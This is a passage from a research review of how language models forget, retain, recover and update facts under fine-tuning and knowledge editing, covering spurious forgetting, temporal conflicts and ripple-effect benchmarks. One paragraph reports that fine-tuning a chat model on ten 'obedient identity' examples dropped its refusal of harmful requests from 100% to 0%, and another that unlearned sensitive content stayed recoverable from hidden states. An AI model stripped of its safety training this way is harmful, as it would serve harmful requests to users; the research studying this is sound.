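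It is less clear that variety itself protects the old facts. O'Neill and colleagues did not control the size of the weight changes, and 24 steps on one repeated sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples. Some or all of the benefit could therefore come from the smaller changes. Settling this would require comparing the two kinds of data with the total change in the weights held equal.

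### Traces of a fact the model can't use

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for signs that the model retained facts it no longer answered questions about. They tracked the log-probability the model gave to a sentence stating each fact. Across three training runs, models trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact in 54 cases, counting each fact separately in each run. In the median case, 69% of the rise in log-probability from the original training still remained.

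The 69% is the share of the rise in log-probability that remained, so the model had not completely lost the fact, even though the sentence had become much less probable. Suppose training raised the log-probability by 10, which multiplies the probability by about 22,000. If 69% of that rise remains after the later training, the sentence has only 4.5% of its peak probability but is still about 1,000 times as probable as before the model learned the fact.

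Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact the model learned after the one in question. In their main text, O'Neill and colleagues say that these answers gave the newest fact, but the count in their appendix includes any later fact. The figure therefore does not show that most of this material came from the newest fact. A model that learns by repeating one sentence may pick up a habit of answering with a recently learned sentence, whatever the question.

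Training also damaged the model's general abilities. After it was taught twenty facts with the gentler method, which uses varied examples, its accuracy on a 100-question test of mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. When O'Neill and colleagues put new invented facts in the prompt, its accuracy on application and composition questions fell from 83.3% before training to 73.9% after it. But when they put the twenty learned facts back in the prompt, the model answered 77.4% of such questions correctly, compared with about 46% from its weights alone. It could still reason with most of the facts when they were in the prompt, so the loss of general ability explains only part of the forgetting.

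None of this proves that the forgotten facts can be recovered. The log-probability of one sentence is indirect evidence, and part of its rise could reflect familiarity with an invented name rather than knowledge of what the sentence claims. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the facts were recoverable, for example by decoding the answers from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers.

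*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tests models that researchers had deliberately trained to forget certain material. A small decoder, trained to produce the forgotten answers from the hidden states of a single layer, still recovered sensitive content. The unlearning methods had mostly kept the models from expressing the material rather than removing it. Accidental forgetting may work differently, but the result shows that a model can fail to give an answer that its hidden states still contain.

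### Getting lost answers back

Recovering forgotten answers is stronger evidence that a model still stores the facts than a raised probability is, provided that the recovery procedure doesn't reteach them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment to rule out reteaching. They pretrained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they next fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

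They then trained the model briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The attributes are random, so the first half provides no information about the second. A model that had lost the facts about the second half should have scored close to zero. The actual model scored nearly 100% when Zheng and colleagues did this within the first 150 steps, and 96% when they did it at the end of the second round of training. Most of the facts had survived, but the model had lost its ability to apply knowledge to the task. They call this ability task alignment, and they named the effect spurious forgetting.

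Zheng and colleagues report a similar reversal in safety training, though it is weaker evidence that nothing was lost. They fine-tuned LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and its score for refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. The original safety training may well have survived, but refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might be enough to teach it again. A model could not learn one person's birthday from examples about other people, however many it was given.

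Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, tried to recover lost skills without further training. After they fine-tuned models on a series of language tasks, a model might answer an earlier task in the terms of a later one. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, one model answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a task it had learned since. They call this pseudo forgetting because they think the model still has the ability but the instruction no longer activates it.

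In the first test, researchers gave the model the opening part of a correct explanation and let it finish the rest. Accuracy recovered, but Llama2-13B needed 30% to 40% of the explanation to return to its old level, and smaller models needed more. Only the first 20% contained no information about the answer, so the models may have relied on that information rather than remembered how to find the answer themselves.

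Their second test appended a meaningless string of tokens to the instruction, using a computer search to find a separate string for each question. For each task, they took 100 questions that the model had once answered correctly and now got wrong, and the strings restored more than 90% of the correct answers. In one version, however, the search looked for a string that would make the model output the correct answer, which might succeed even if the model had never known how to find that answer, especially when there are only two or three possible labels. The other versions are more convincing because they aimed only for the first 20% of a correct explanation and left the model to work out the rest. Running the same search on a model that had never learned the task would be a good control.

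These experiments tested somewhat different kinds of memory. Zheng and colleagues recovered facts learned in pretraining, and Sun and colleagues recovered skills. O'Neill and colleagues taught their facts in a few dozen training steps, and facts learned so briefly may be easier to lose permanently.

### How facts can disappear and return

Palit and colleagues found that a model partly recovered forgotten facts while training only on facts about other people. They pretrained the model on two groups of invented people, drawing each group's answers, such as home towns, from a separate set. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's set. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

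The collapse happens because the model learns what the new facts have in common before it learns each one. All the new answers come from the second set, so raising the score of every answer in that set quickly reduces the loss. Questions about the old people have the same form as questions about the new ones, so the change affects the answers to both.

Suppose the model scores Boston 6, Chicago 4 and Lyon 3 as the home town of someone in the first group. Boston is correct, and Lyon belongs to the second set. If training adds 5 to every answer in the second set, Lyon rises to 8 and the model answers Lyon. It still scores Boston above Chicago, and subtracting the 5 would restore the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift in the scores of the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

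The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of this fixed size and leaves less for the information specific to each person. At first this helps the model's predictions about the new people, because its person-specific information about them is wrong. Once the model has learned their individual facts, the shift weakens correct information, so training reduces the shift, which also makes the old facts accessible again.

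Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, and tracked real facts it could already recall. When the new facts concerned invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, as before. The collapse was deeper and longer with four times as many people. When the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, recall of the old facts never recovered. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training did not undo it.

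Removing only the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix still brought back most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. This is good evidence that much of the apparent loss was a single shared shift, at least in this one model with these two kinds of new facts. It also suggests that whatever makes a group of new facts easy to learn together may be what keeps the old facts hidden.

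### Faster relearning

The model relearns a forgotten fact faster than it would learn a new one, which also suggests that something remains. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this advantage, called savings, in his 1885 studies of human memory. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured it in Qwen2.5-1.5B while controlling for familiarity. One version of the model learned an invented fact. A second saw the same name and answer equally often, but never connected to each other. A third was taught a wrong answer to the same question. All three then received identical training on other new facts.

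Zhou then retrained the model on the original facts and measured how quickly the odds of the right answer rose. Averaged over the early updates, the rise was 0.177 log-odds units greater for facts the model had once known, which means the odds grew by a factor about 19% larger. Having learned a wrong answer gave no such advantage. This partly addresses the concern about the log-probabilities in the twenty-fact experiment, because the benefit here can't come merely from having seen the name or the answer before.

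The effect is small, however. Previous learning saved only 0.69 of the fewer than four updates needed to teach a fact from scratch, or about 18%. Forgetting was also incomplete, because the model still favoured the right answer more for facts it had once learned when the comparison was made. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference. Zhou tried to induce complete forgetting with harsher training, but that wrecked the model's ability to predict text. The experiment therefore shows savings for partly forgotten facts, but does not settle whether a fully forgotten fact leaves any trace in the model.

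### Damage that doesn't reverse

The same experiments also contain evidence of lasting loss. Palit and colleagues found that the common shift accounted for the sudden collapse, but each old fact also drifted on its own toward the answers of similar new facts. This drift accumulated, and removing the common shift did not undo it. The drift was the main cause of forgetting when the old and new answers came from the same set. Such overlap must occur often in practice, since a model learning where some people live will often need city names it already associates with other people.

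Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, find another kind of damage in the output embeddings. Each token has its own output embedding, a list of numbers that the model compares with its final hidden state to score that token as a possible next token. Training on Korean text, for example, lowers the scores of many English tokens at nearly every step because those tokens are almost never the right continuation. Each correction to their embeddings is tiny, but Adam, the usual method for computing weight updates, scales up small corrections that keep pointing in the same direction. Over a long training run, the embeddings of the absent tokens drift far from their original values.

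Han and colleagues tested this by freezing the output embeddings that received the smallest gradients, which belong mostly to such tokens. In five models with up to 1.4 billion weights, this prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned from the Korean text. Editing the drifted embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, perhaps because the rest of the network had changed too.

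This seems to conflict with Palit and colleagues' success in restoring facts after training. But Han and colleagues measured forgetting as a rise in the loss on ordinary text, which reflects grammar and style as well as facts, and they trained their models on 40 million tokens of a different language. The failure of one repair also shows only that one small correction doesn't always restore a lost ability, not that the information is gone.

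A repair that uses the original weights can't show that the fine-tuned model by itself still held what it had lost. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning, keeps the strongest components of the change to each weight matrix, and discards the rest as noise. Across 14 fine-tuned models, this reversed about 81% of the damage to other benchmark scores while keeping 97% of the accuracy on the new task. The method is useful to a developer who has both versions, but the recovered abilities could have come from the original weights. Putting those weights back would restore every lost ability even in a model whose weights had been overwritten with random numbers.

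Hidden knowledge also does not reliably predict which facts a model will forget. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, to their identifiers. Signs that the model already held a match without expressing it helped predict which matches it would learn, but did not predict which of the 43 matches it already got right would be lost. The model was much more likely to lose matches that did not appear in the fine-tuning data. With only 43 matches, however, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of hidden knowledge on forgetting.

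### Do edited facts last as long as original ones?

Facts inserted by knowledge editing seem more fragile than those learned in pretraining. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) inserted 50 false facts into GPT-2 XL, an older model, using several methods, including ROME, which makes a small change to a single layer so that the subject of a fact leads to a new answer. They then fine-tuned the edited models on four kinds of data, from web text to film reviews, after removing passages related to the inserted facts.

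The model's original facts held steady at about 80% during this fine-tuning, while the edited facts generally did worse. How well the edits lasted depended heavily on the editing method. Edits made with MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate the weight changes, lasted about as well as original facts in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. ROME's edits did worst in those three and best in the fourth, where the fine-tuning data had the same format as the edits. Wen and Zhang found a similar pattern in the larger Llama3-8B when they fine-tuned it on questions and answers.

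Edited answers faded sooner than original facts, even though they began with a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the original facts. In one example, the model first completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with Microsoft. After a ROME edit, it gave Apple a probability of 99.2%. After two passes through unrelated web text, its top answer was Intel, at 24.7%, followed by Nokia. When an edit faded, the model usually gave a third answer of the same kind, as it did here, and seldom the original one. A developer who checks only whether the original answer has returned would miss this kind of failure.

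Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases the old fact. But O'Neill and colleagues cite Holmov and colleagues (2026), who tested edits made with ROME and with MEMIT, a version of ROME that edits many facts at once. Holmov's team reversed more than 70% of these edits by disabling fewer than 10% of the edited weights. Evidently, a fact can be recoverable from a model's weights even when it is absent from the model's likely answers.

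It is uncertain why edits are fragile. Wen and Zhang suggest the reason is that an original fact appears in many different sentences during pretraining, while an edit relies on one pattern in a few layers. The evidence is better for the claim about layers. When they fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth of the model's 48, well away from the edits, the edited facts lasted as well as the original ones. The claim about varied sentences fits poorly with the crossed experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, where teaching the first fact with varied examples did not clearly help the model retain it. That experiment used twenty-four examples, though, far fewer than a well-known fact receives in pretraining, so a larger number of varied examples might still help.

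### Answers that depend on the wording

A fact that is hidden but not lost can lead to conflicting answers, as in the home-town example. Asked openly where the person comes from, the model answers Lyon, because training has raised the scores of the whole set of answers that includes Lyon. Asked to choose between Boston and Chicago, it could still pick Boston, the correct answer. In the small network that Palit and colleagues used to study the mechanism, the correct answer still ranked first within its own set for most of the old facts, even when recall was at its lowest.

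Changing the prompt can also restore lost abilities in full-sized models. O'Neill and colleagues cite experiments by Kotha and colleagues (2024) in which lost behaviour returned when the prompt looked less like the fine-tuning data. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), models often give a false answer even though they hold the right one internally, and reasoning can sometimes recover it. A model could therefore contradict itself by giving a false answer immediately and the right one after reasoning.

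The twenty-fact experiment suggests that such mixed results are common. With varied examples, the model answered 46% of the questions about earlier facts correctly and missed every question in only three cases, so for many facts it must have answered some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Some of this reflects difficulty, since applying a fact is harder than stating it, but the user gets conflicting answers either way. With repeated statements, accuracy was 1%, and the model missed every question about nearly all the earlier facts. Varied examples preserved far more knowledge but also left more facts that the model got right on only some questions, so a higher retention score can go along with more contradictions.

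The wording of a question can substantially change a model's answer probabilities even when its weights stay the same. Zhou compared the probabilities that a model gave for the same fact under different question templates and found an average distance of 0.191, where 0 means identical. Retraining the model with a different random seed produced distances as low as 0.040, though Zhou warns that the two figures measure different things and should not be treated as interchangeable.

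A developer who tests each fact with only one question may therefore reteach a fact that a different question would have brought out, or may overlook that users who word the question differently still get the wrong answer. Likewise, if a model stops giving outdated or private information in response to one wording, it may still give it in response to another.

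## Can the old and new versions of a fact coexist in one model?

A model's weights can store both the old and new versions of a fact, because pretraining text spans many years. For example, Jeff Bezos ran Amazon until July 2021, and Andy Jassy has run it since. A model might name Bezos when a user asks who the chief executive is, and Jassy when the user asks who it was in 2024. Researchers call this kind of inconsistency intra-memory conflict, as opposed to a conflict between the model's weights and a document in its prompt.

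### A newer answer that needs a date

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, study one form of it, which they call parametric temporal conflict ("parametric" means stored in the weights). Their definition has two conditions. When the question q has no date, the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one:

P(old given q) > P(new given q).

When the question also has a date cue c from the period of the new answer, the new answer is clearly ahead:

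P(new given q, c) ≫ P(old given q, c).

A model can meet these conditions without having learned the fact, because it gives some tiny probability even to unfamiliar names, and one of the two probabilities will always be larger. Hossain and colleagues therefore keep only records where the new answer's average log-probability per token is at least −3 when the question includes a date.

Suppose a model's average log-probabilities for "Who is the CEO of Amazon?" are −0.8 for Bezos and −1.5 for Jassy. For "As of 2024, who was the CEO of Amazon?" they are −1.4 for Bezos and −0.9 for Jassy. Adding the date makes Jassy the more likely answer, and his score of −0.9 is above the filter's threshold of −3, so this counts as a conflict. If the scores for the dated question had been −5 for Bezos and −4 for Jassy, the order would still have reversed, but the filter would have counted this as missing knowledge.

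The filter is lenient, since an average of −3 means a typical probability of about 5% per token, and a three-token name can pass with a total probability of about 1 in 8,000. Passing shows that the model gives the new name a non-negligible probability, but the model may still not write it unprompted. The exact threshold seems to matter little, since the four models tested rank in the same order at −2.5 and −3.5.

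### How common the conflict is

The test set has 8,746 records from Wikidata, a public database. Each describes one person succeeding another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024. Automatic checks excluded vacancies, shared posts and very short tenures. The four models are open base models with no instruction tuning.

| Model | Conflicts, as a share of retained records | Number of conflicts | New answer recovered by a date prefix | Answer flipped by activation patching |
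|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% | 101 | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 248 | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5% | 481 | 79% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 596 | 81% | 82% |

Conflict explains only a small part of the models' outdated answers. Each model favoured the old name in 53% to 54% of all records, but conflicts made up only about one in eight of these cases for Llama and fewer than one in 40 for the smallest Qwen model. In the rest, the new name failed the filter or the model favoured the old name even with a date. Rates this close to half also suggest that many of the choices were random guesses between two unfamiliar names.

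The conflicts also differ from model to model. At least one of the four models had a conflict on 1,287 records, but all four had one on only six. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models, which have the same architecture and training data, shared only 38. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021, possibly because the newer name had little time to appear in text before the training data ended.

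These rates don't show how often users would encounter the problem, because the records cover only positions whose holder changed, and the test compares the probabilities of two names supplied in advance. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, they often produced a definition or other text that named nobody, and no method the researchers tried consistently produced the newer name.

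### What a date changes

The recovery figures in the table come from putting a short prefix such as "In 2024:" before the undated question. They are less independent than they look, because Hossain and colleagues selected conflicts in which a similar wording, "As of 2024", already favoured the newer answer. So in 19% to 39% of conflicts, the model favoured the newer answer with one dated wording but not with the other. Telling the model to give the most up-to-date fact recovered far fewer, 15% to 42%, perhaps because a base model has little basis for deciding which date is current.

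Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Hossain and colleagues copied the state at the last token of the dated question into the run on the undated one, one layer at a time. At the best layer, this flipped the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts, so the model can produce the newer answer to the undated question without any change to its weights. The result is weaker evidence about where the model stores the preference, because the best layers were near the output. In Llama, the best layer was the last one, where copying the state comes close to copying the answer itself.

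A stricter test added the average difference between dated and undated states to the model's state. This recovered the newer answer in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. For Mistral, the difference was small (29% versus 24%). In one model, the random change flipped nearly a third of the answers, which suggests that many of these preferences are slight.

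To use any of this, a developer would need to know which questions have a conflict. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal states, and it scored a random conflict above a random non-conflict 47% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. A developer could instead add a date to every question, but that changed the preferred answer in 2% to 7% of a sample of records without a conflict. Such records are far more numerous, so these changes could cancel much of the benefit. The experiment also took its dates from the new office-holder's term, but a deployed system would have to use today's date, which may fall after the model's training data ends.

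All these conflicts come from pretraining. They show that two versions of a fact can coexist, but not that sequential updates cause it.

### Training on altered facts

Fine-tuning can also leave a model with both the old and new answers. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) took 400 facts for each of five relations, such as capitals and authors, and replaced every answer with a wrong one, so that Germany's capital, for example, became Paris. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the altered facts in two stages. The model first memorised pairs joined by a meaningless token, as in "Germany X Paris". Further training on ordinary questions taught it what the token meant.

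Before this training, the model could recall 30% of the original facts, or about 600. Wu and colleagues tested it afterwards with ten new wordings for each relation.

| Answers the model gave after training | Share of the facts it had known |
|---|---|
| Both the original and the altered answer | 37.2% |
| Only the altered answer | 29.1% |
| Neither | 21.4% |
| Only the original answer | 12.2% |

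Training on the altered fact often added a new answer without removing the old one. Getting both answers was the most common result, and the original answer survived in some form for nearly half of the known facts. Wu and colleagues do not state whether the two answers came from different wordings or sometimes from a single response.

The two-stage method may have made this more likely. The model memorised the altered facts with a new token instead of the ordinary words for the relation, so its existing response to those words may have changed less. Wu and colleagues did not run the same test with ordinary fine-tuning. They measured the 37.2% only with this method and this small pretrained model, after one update rather than a long series.

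### Old answers that come back

An old answer can disappear after one update and return after later ones. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) taught a model that the footballer Danny Welbeck had moved from Manchester United to Arsenal, then taught it about other players' transfers. With three existing methods, the model went back to answering Manchester United.

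They explain such reversals with the margin between the two answers:

margin = log P(new) − log P(old).

The model favours the new answer as long as it is more probable than the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the new answer, but its loss has no term for the old one. The two answers are also usually of the same kind, such as two football clubs, so a training step that makes one more probable can also make the other somewhat more probable. Nguyen and colleagues found that the old answer kept a high probability during ordinary fine-tuning, even as the model learned the new one.

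Suppose that after an update the new answer has a probability of 90% and the old one 9%. The margin is log 10, or about 2.3. If later training lowers the margin by 3, it becomes −0.7, and the old answer is twice as probable as the new one. If the first update had pushed the old answer down to 0.09%, the margin would have been about 6.9, and after the same later training the new answer would still be 50 times as probable as the old one. In both cases, the model would give the new answer if tested straight after the first update.

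More generally, if later training changes the weights by d, then

new margin ≥ old margin + g · d − (κ/2)|d|².

Here g is the gradient of the margin, and κ is an upper limit on the margin's curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes nearby. The developer can't control g · d because they don't yet know what the later training will be. But they can make the margin larger and the curvature smaller, and Nguyen and colleagues designed a method called CoRSA to do both.

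CoRSA trains a LoRA adapter. It widens the margin with direct preference optimization, which raises the new answer's probability relative to the old one's. It reduces curvature with sharpness-aware minimization. Each step of this method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Where the gradients for learning the new answer and for widening the margin oppose each other, CoRSA removes the opposing parts. Training takes about 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as with ordinary LoRA.

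Nguyen and colleagues trained models on one set of altered facts, CounterFact, and then on a second set, MQuAKE. They measured how often the original answers to the first set came back. F-Learning, one of the methods they compared, makes the model forget the old fact before it learns the new one.

| Method | Old answers returning, Llama-3.1-8B | Old answers returning, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 11.5% | 17.1% |
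| MEMIT | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| F-Learning | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| CoRSA | 3.7% | 7.7% |

LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so an old answer can return when the adapter changes. But old answers also returned after MEMIT, which edits the original weights directly. This fits the earlier finding that a model can retain traces of facts after twenty updates, even when it no longer answers questions about them.

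CoRSA has the lowest rates, but it is less clear that it prevents old answers from returning, because some had never gone away. In Qwen3-4B, the old answer was still there after the first set of updates in 9.8% of cases with LoRA and 1.3% with CoRSA. Nguyen and colleagues' definition doesn't make clear whether the figures in the table include those cases. If they do, the rates rose by nearly the same amount, 7.3 points with LoRA and 6.4 with CoRSA, and CoRSA's main benefit would be that it suppresses the old answer more thoroughly at the start. If the table counts only answers that had disappeared, CoRSA also more than halves the rate of return.

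### How two versions compete inside a model

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, deliberately created conflicts to see where they arise. They continued the pretraining of four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of these people, the data contained two biographies that differed only in the person's university or employer. They also trained a copy of each model on the same data without the second biographies. When asked about the disputed detail, the models trained on both biographies gave the second biography's version about half the time.

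Pham and colleagues then converted the state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the conflicted model and its twin became more certain at the same rate until about layer 40. After that, the twin's uncertainty kept falling toward zero, while the conflicted model's rose as probability moved to the competing answer. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last few layers. This agrees with the patching results of Hossain and colleagues, which also pointed to late layers. However, both methods read the model close to its output and could miss earlier causes.

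Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. Copying the state of one late attention layer from the twin into the conflicted model switched the answer to the first biography's version in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. With real facts, which Pham and colleagues had paired with false versions during training, the range was only 14% to 43%. They suggest that real names are harder to control because those names already appear in many places in the pretraining data.

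Pham and colleagues also looked for a general mechanism for handling conflicts by finding parts of the attention layers that mattered in at least half the cases. Copying only those parts switched between 5% and 52% of answers about invented people, and between 3% and 29% of those about real facts. They therefore think that each version probably has its own pathway and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. Their search was fairly coarse, so a shared mechanism could still exist. If they are right, no part of the model compares the two versions and detects the conflict.

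Both biographies were in the same training data, so this study doesn't show what happens when one version arrives long after the other.

### When both versions can be right

Keeping both versions of a fact is harmless, and even desirable, if the model also keeps the dates for each. For example, Jeff Bezos was Amazon's chief executive in 2015, and Andy Jassy was in 2024. Dates can't reconcile a true fact with a version altered to be false, because Berlin and Paris can't both be the capital of Germany today.

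In the Amazon example, it takes three questions to tell apart a model that keeps both versions properly, one with a temporal conflict, and one that has overwritten the old version.

| Question | Both versions kept with their dates | Temporal conflict | Old version overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the CEO of Amazon? | Jassy | **Bezos** (wrong) | Jassy |
| As of 2024, who was the CEO of Amazon? | Jassy | Jassy | Jassy |
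| As of 2015, who was the CEO of Amazon? | Bezos | Bezos | **Jassy** (wrong) |

The undated question detects only the temporal conflict, and the 2015 question detects only the overwritten history. The 2024 question detects neither, since all three models answer it correctly.

The answers in the conflict column don't strictly contradict each other, since Bezos could have returned after 2024. They become contradictory if the model also answers that he has not been chief executive since 2021. When a question doesn't give a date, the model has to assume one. "Bezos" would be right for 2020, but it is the wrong answer for a user asking today.

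How a developer words the new fact could affect whether it can coexist with the old one in a model. "Andy Jassy is the CEO of Amazon" contradicts older text that names Jeff Bezos as CEO, but "Andy Jassy became CEO of Amazon in July 2021" does not. Undated old documents that a developer mixes into later training can also reinforce an outdated answer.

Suppressing the old answer could make the model worse at questions about the past. CoRSA trains the model to make "Bezos" less probable as the answer to an undated question, and that could also make it less probable when the question is about 2015. In their measures of old answers, Nguyen and colleagues count every reappearance as an error and do not test whether the model can still give the old answer about the past. A method that erased the old fact entirely would therefore get a perfect score on those measures.

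## Does a new fact change the beliefs that depend on it?

A new fact often doesn't change the beliefs that depend on it. Researchers call the changes that should follow from an update its ripple effects. They have studied these mostly through knowledge editing, because an edit changes one known fact, which makes it easier to tell which other answers should change. They also test edits for portability, which is how well the model uses the new fact in questions that require reasoning from it, and locality, which is how far unrelated answers stay the same.

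### One edit and six kinds of question

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits based on Wikidata. Half of the edits add recent real facts, and the other half replace a true answer with a false one of the same type. One edit gives the musician Prince a sibling he never had, Nicholas Carminowe. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions of up to six types.

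| Type | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
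| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The first four types test portability, and the last two test locality. All the questions are about facts within two steps of the edited one, so the benchmark would not reveal whether an edit to the capital of France had changed the model's answer about the population of Poland.

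Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits and only questions that relied on facts the model already knew. For example, after an edit that made Carminowe Prince's sibling, they would ask for the sibling's profession only if the model already knew Carminowe's profession. A wrong answer therefore more likely means that the model failed to connect two facts than that it didn't know one of them.

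### What the 2023 tests found

The 2023 tests covered ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. MEND uses a second network to calculate the weight changes. Average scores over the six types ranged from 38% to 66%. These averages overstate how well the methods update dependent beliefs, because some of the types require little or no inference. For example, on edits about popular subjects, MEMIT averaged 49.6% with GPT-2 XL, including 100% on both subject aliasing and preservation. On the three types that require the model to combine facts or reverse a relation, it scored 6.7%, 45.2% and 21.2%, an average of 24%.

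Logical generalization was especially difficult when the subjects were popular. On these questions, ROME with GPT-J scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular subject affects more facts, so the model has more to change.

The best method put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. With the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model and popular subjects, it scored 57.2% on logical generalization, compared with 22.0% for ROME, and 78.0% on relation specificity, compared with 20.6%. These results are for old models, but O'Neill and colleagues found the same kind of gap with Qwen3-4B in 2026. A model may be able to work out the consequences of a fact and still not do so after an edit.

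The prompt was no complete cure. GPT-3 scored only 31.0% on logical generalization for popular subjects, partly because it often declined to answer.

Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers for each of several combinations of model and method. After ROME edits to LLaMA, 20.5% were the original answer, 45% were evasive (such as "a mystery"), and 34.5% were some other wrong answer or unrelated text. When the fact was in the prompt instead, 71% were evasive. The benchmark counts all of these as wrong, but an evasive answer doesn't contradict the new fact, while the original answer usually does. The advantage of prompting over editing may therefore be greater in consistency than in accuracy.

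### Results from 2026

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran newer editors on 839 of the edits about popular subjects, applying them in successive batches of ten. These are some of the results for LLaMA3 with 8 billion weights.

| Editor | The edited fact itself | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
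|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 58.2% | 36.1% |
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 43.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 72.4% |

AlphaEdit restricts its weight changes to directions that leave a chosen set of old facts undisturbed. Editors of this kind first set an internal target for each fact, a list of numbers that leads the model to the new answer, and then change the weights to produce it. JNO, Huang and colleagues' own method, sets the targets for a fact and its consequences together. It makes smaller changes where the model represents an edited fact much like one that should stay the same, and it skips an edit if the targets don't lead to the right answers. It skipped 3.7% of the edits, and these count against it in the table.

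ROME's score for logical generalization is far above the 22.0% it reached with LLaMA in 2023, but this is not evidence that propagation improved, because in 2026 every editor received the dependent facts as well as the edited one. Huang and colleagues generated the dependent facts with logical rules, and the editors wrote them directly into the weights. The test therefore partly measures whether a model remembers consequences it was taught, rather than whether it infers them.

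The 2026 test was also harder because it counted failed edits and applied hundreds of edits to the same model. This may be why subject aliasing scores, which were never below 86.8% in 2023, fell to between 58% and 73% in the table. Huang and colleagues did not test putting the fact in the prompt, so their results do not show whether any editor now matches that method.

Leaving out failed edits can also make scores hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a RippleEdits test of models that write by filling in masked tokens. Between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed the success check, depending on the model and method, so the scores cover different sets of facts. A method that succeeds only on easy facts can look better at propagation than one that also succeeds on hard ones. Comparing only the edits that succeeded under both conditions removes this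 problem, but only eight or nine of those facts per model had logical generalization questions.

### An experiment with exact probabilities

RippleEdits tests consequences that follow with certainty. To test facts that only make other facts more or less likely, Hase and colleagues needed to know the exact probability a model should assign to each claim, so they invented a world and trained a model only on text about it.

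The world has entities taken from Wikidata and ten relations in five dependent pairs. For instance, a person's place of education affects their occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. Hase and colleagues generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world. Some are joined by "and" or "or", negated, or labelled true or false. The sentences sometimes contradict each other about a fact, but the most frequent answer is always correct. They trained a model with 83 million weights on about five passes through this text, after which it could recall more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

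The right probabilities came from a Bayesian calculation on the same text. It estimates where a person studied by counting sentences, with one added to each count so that no school has a probability of zero:

P(school) = (sentences naming the school + 1) / (all sentences about the person's education + number of schools).

It then applies the law of total probability, as in the species example, to get the probability of each occupation.

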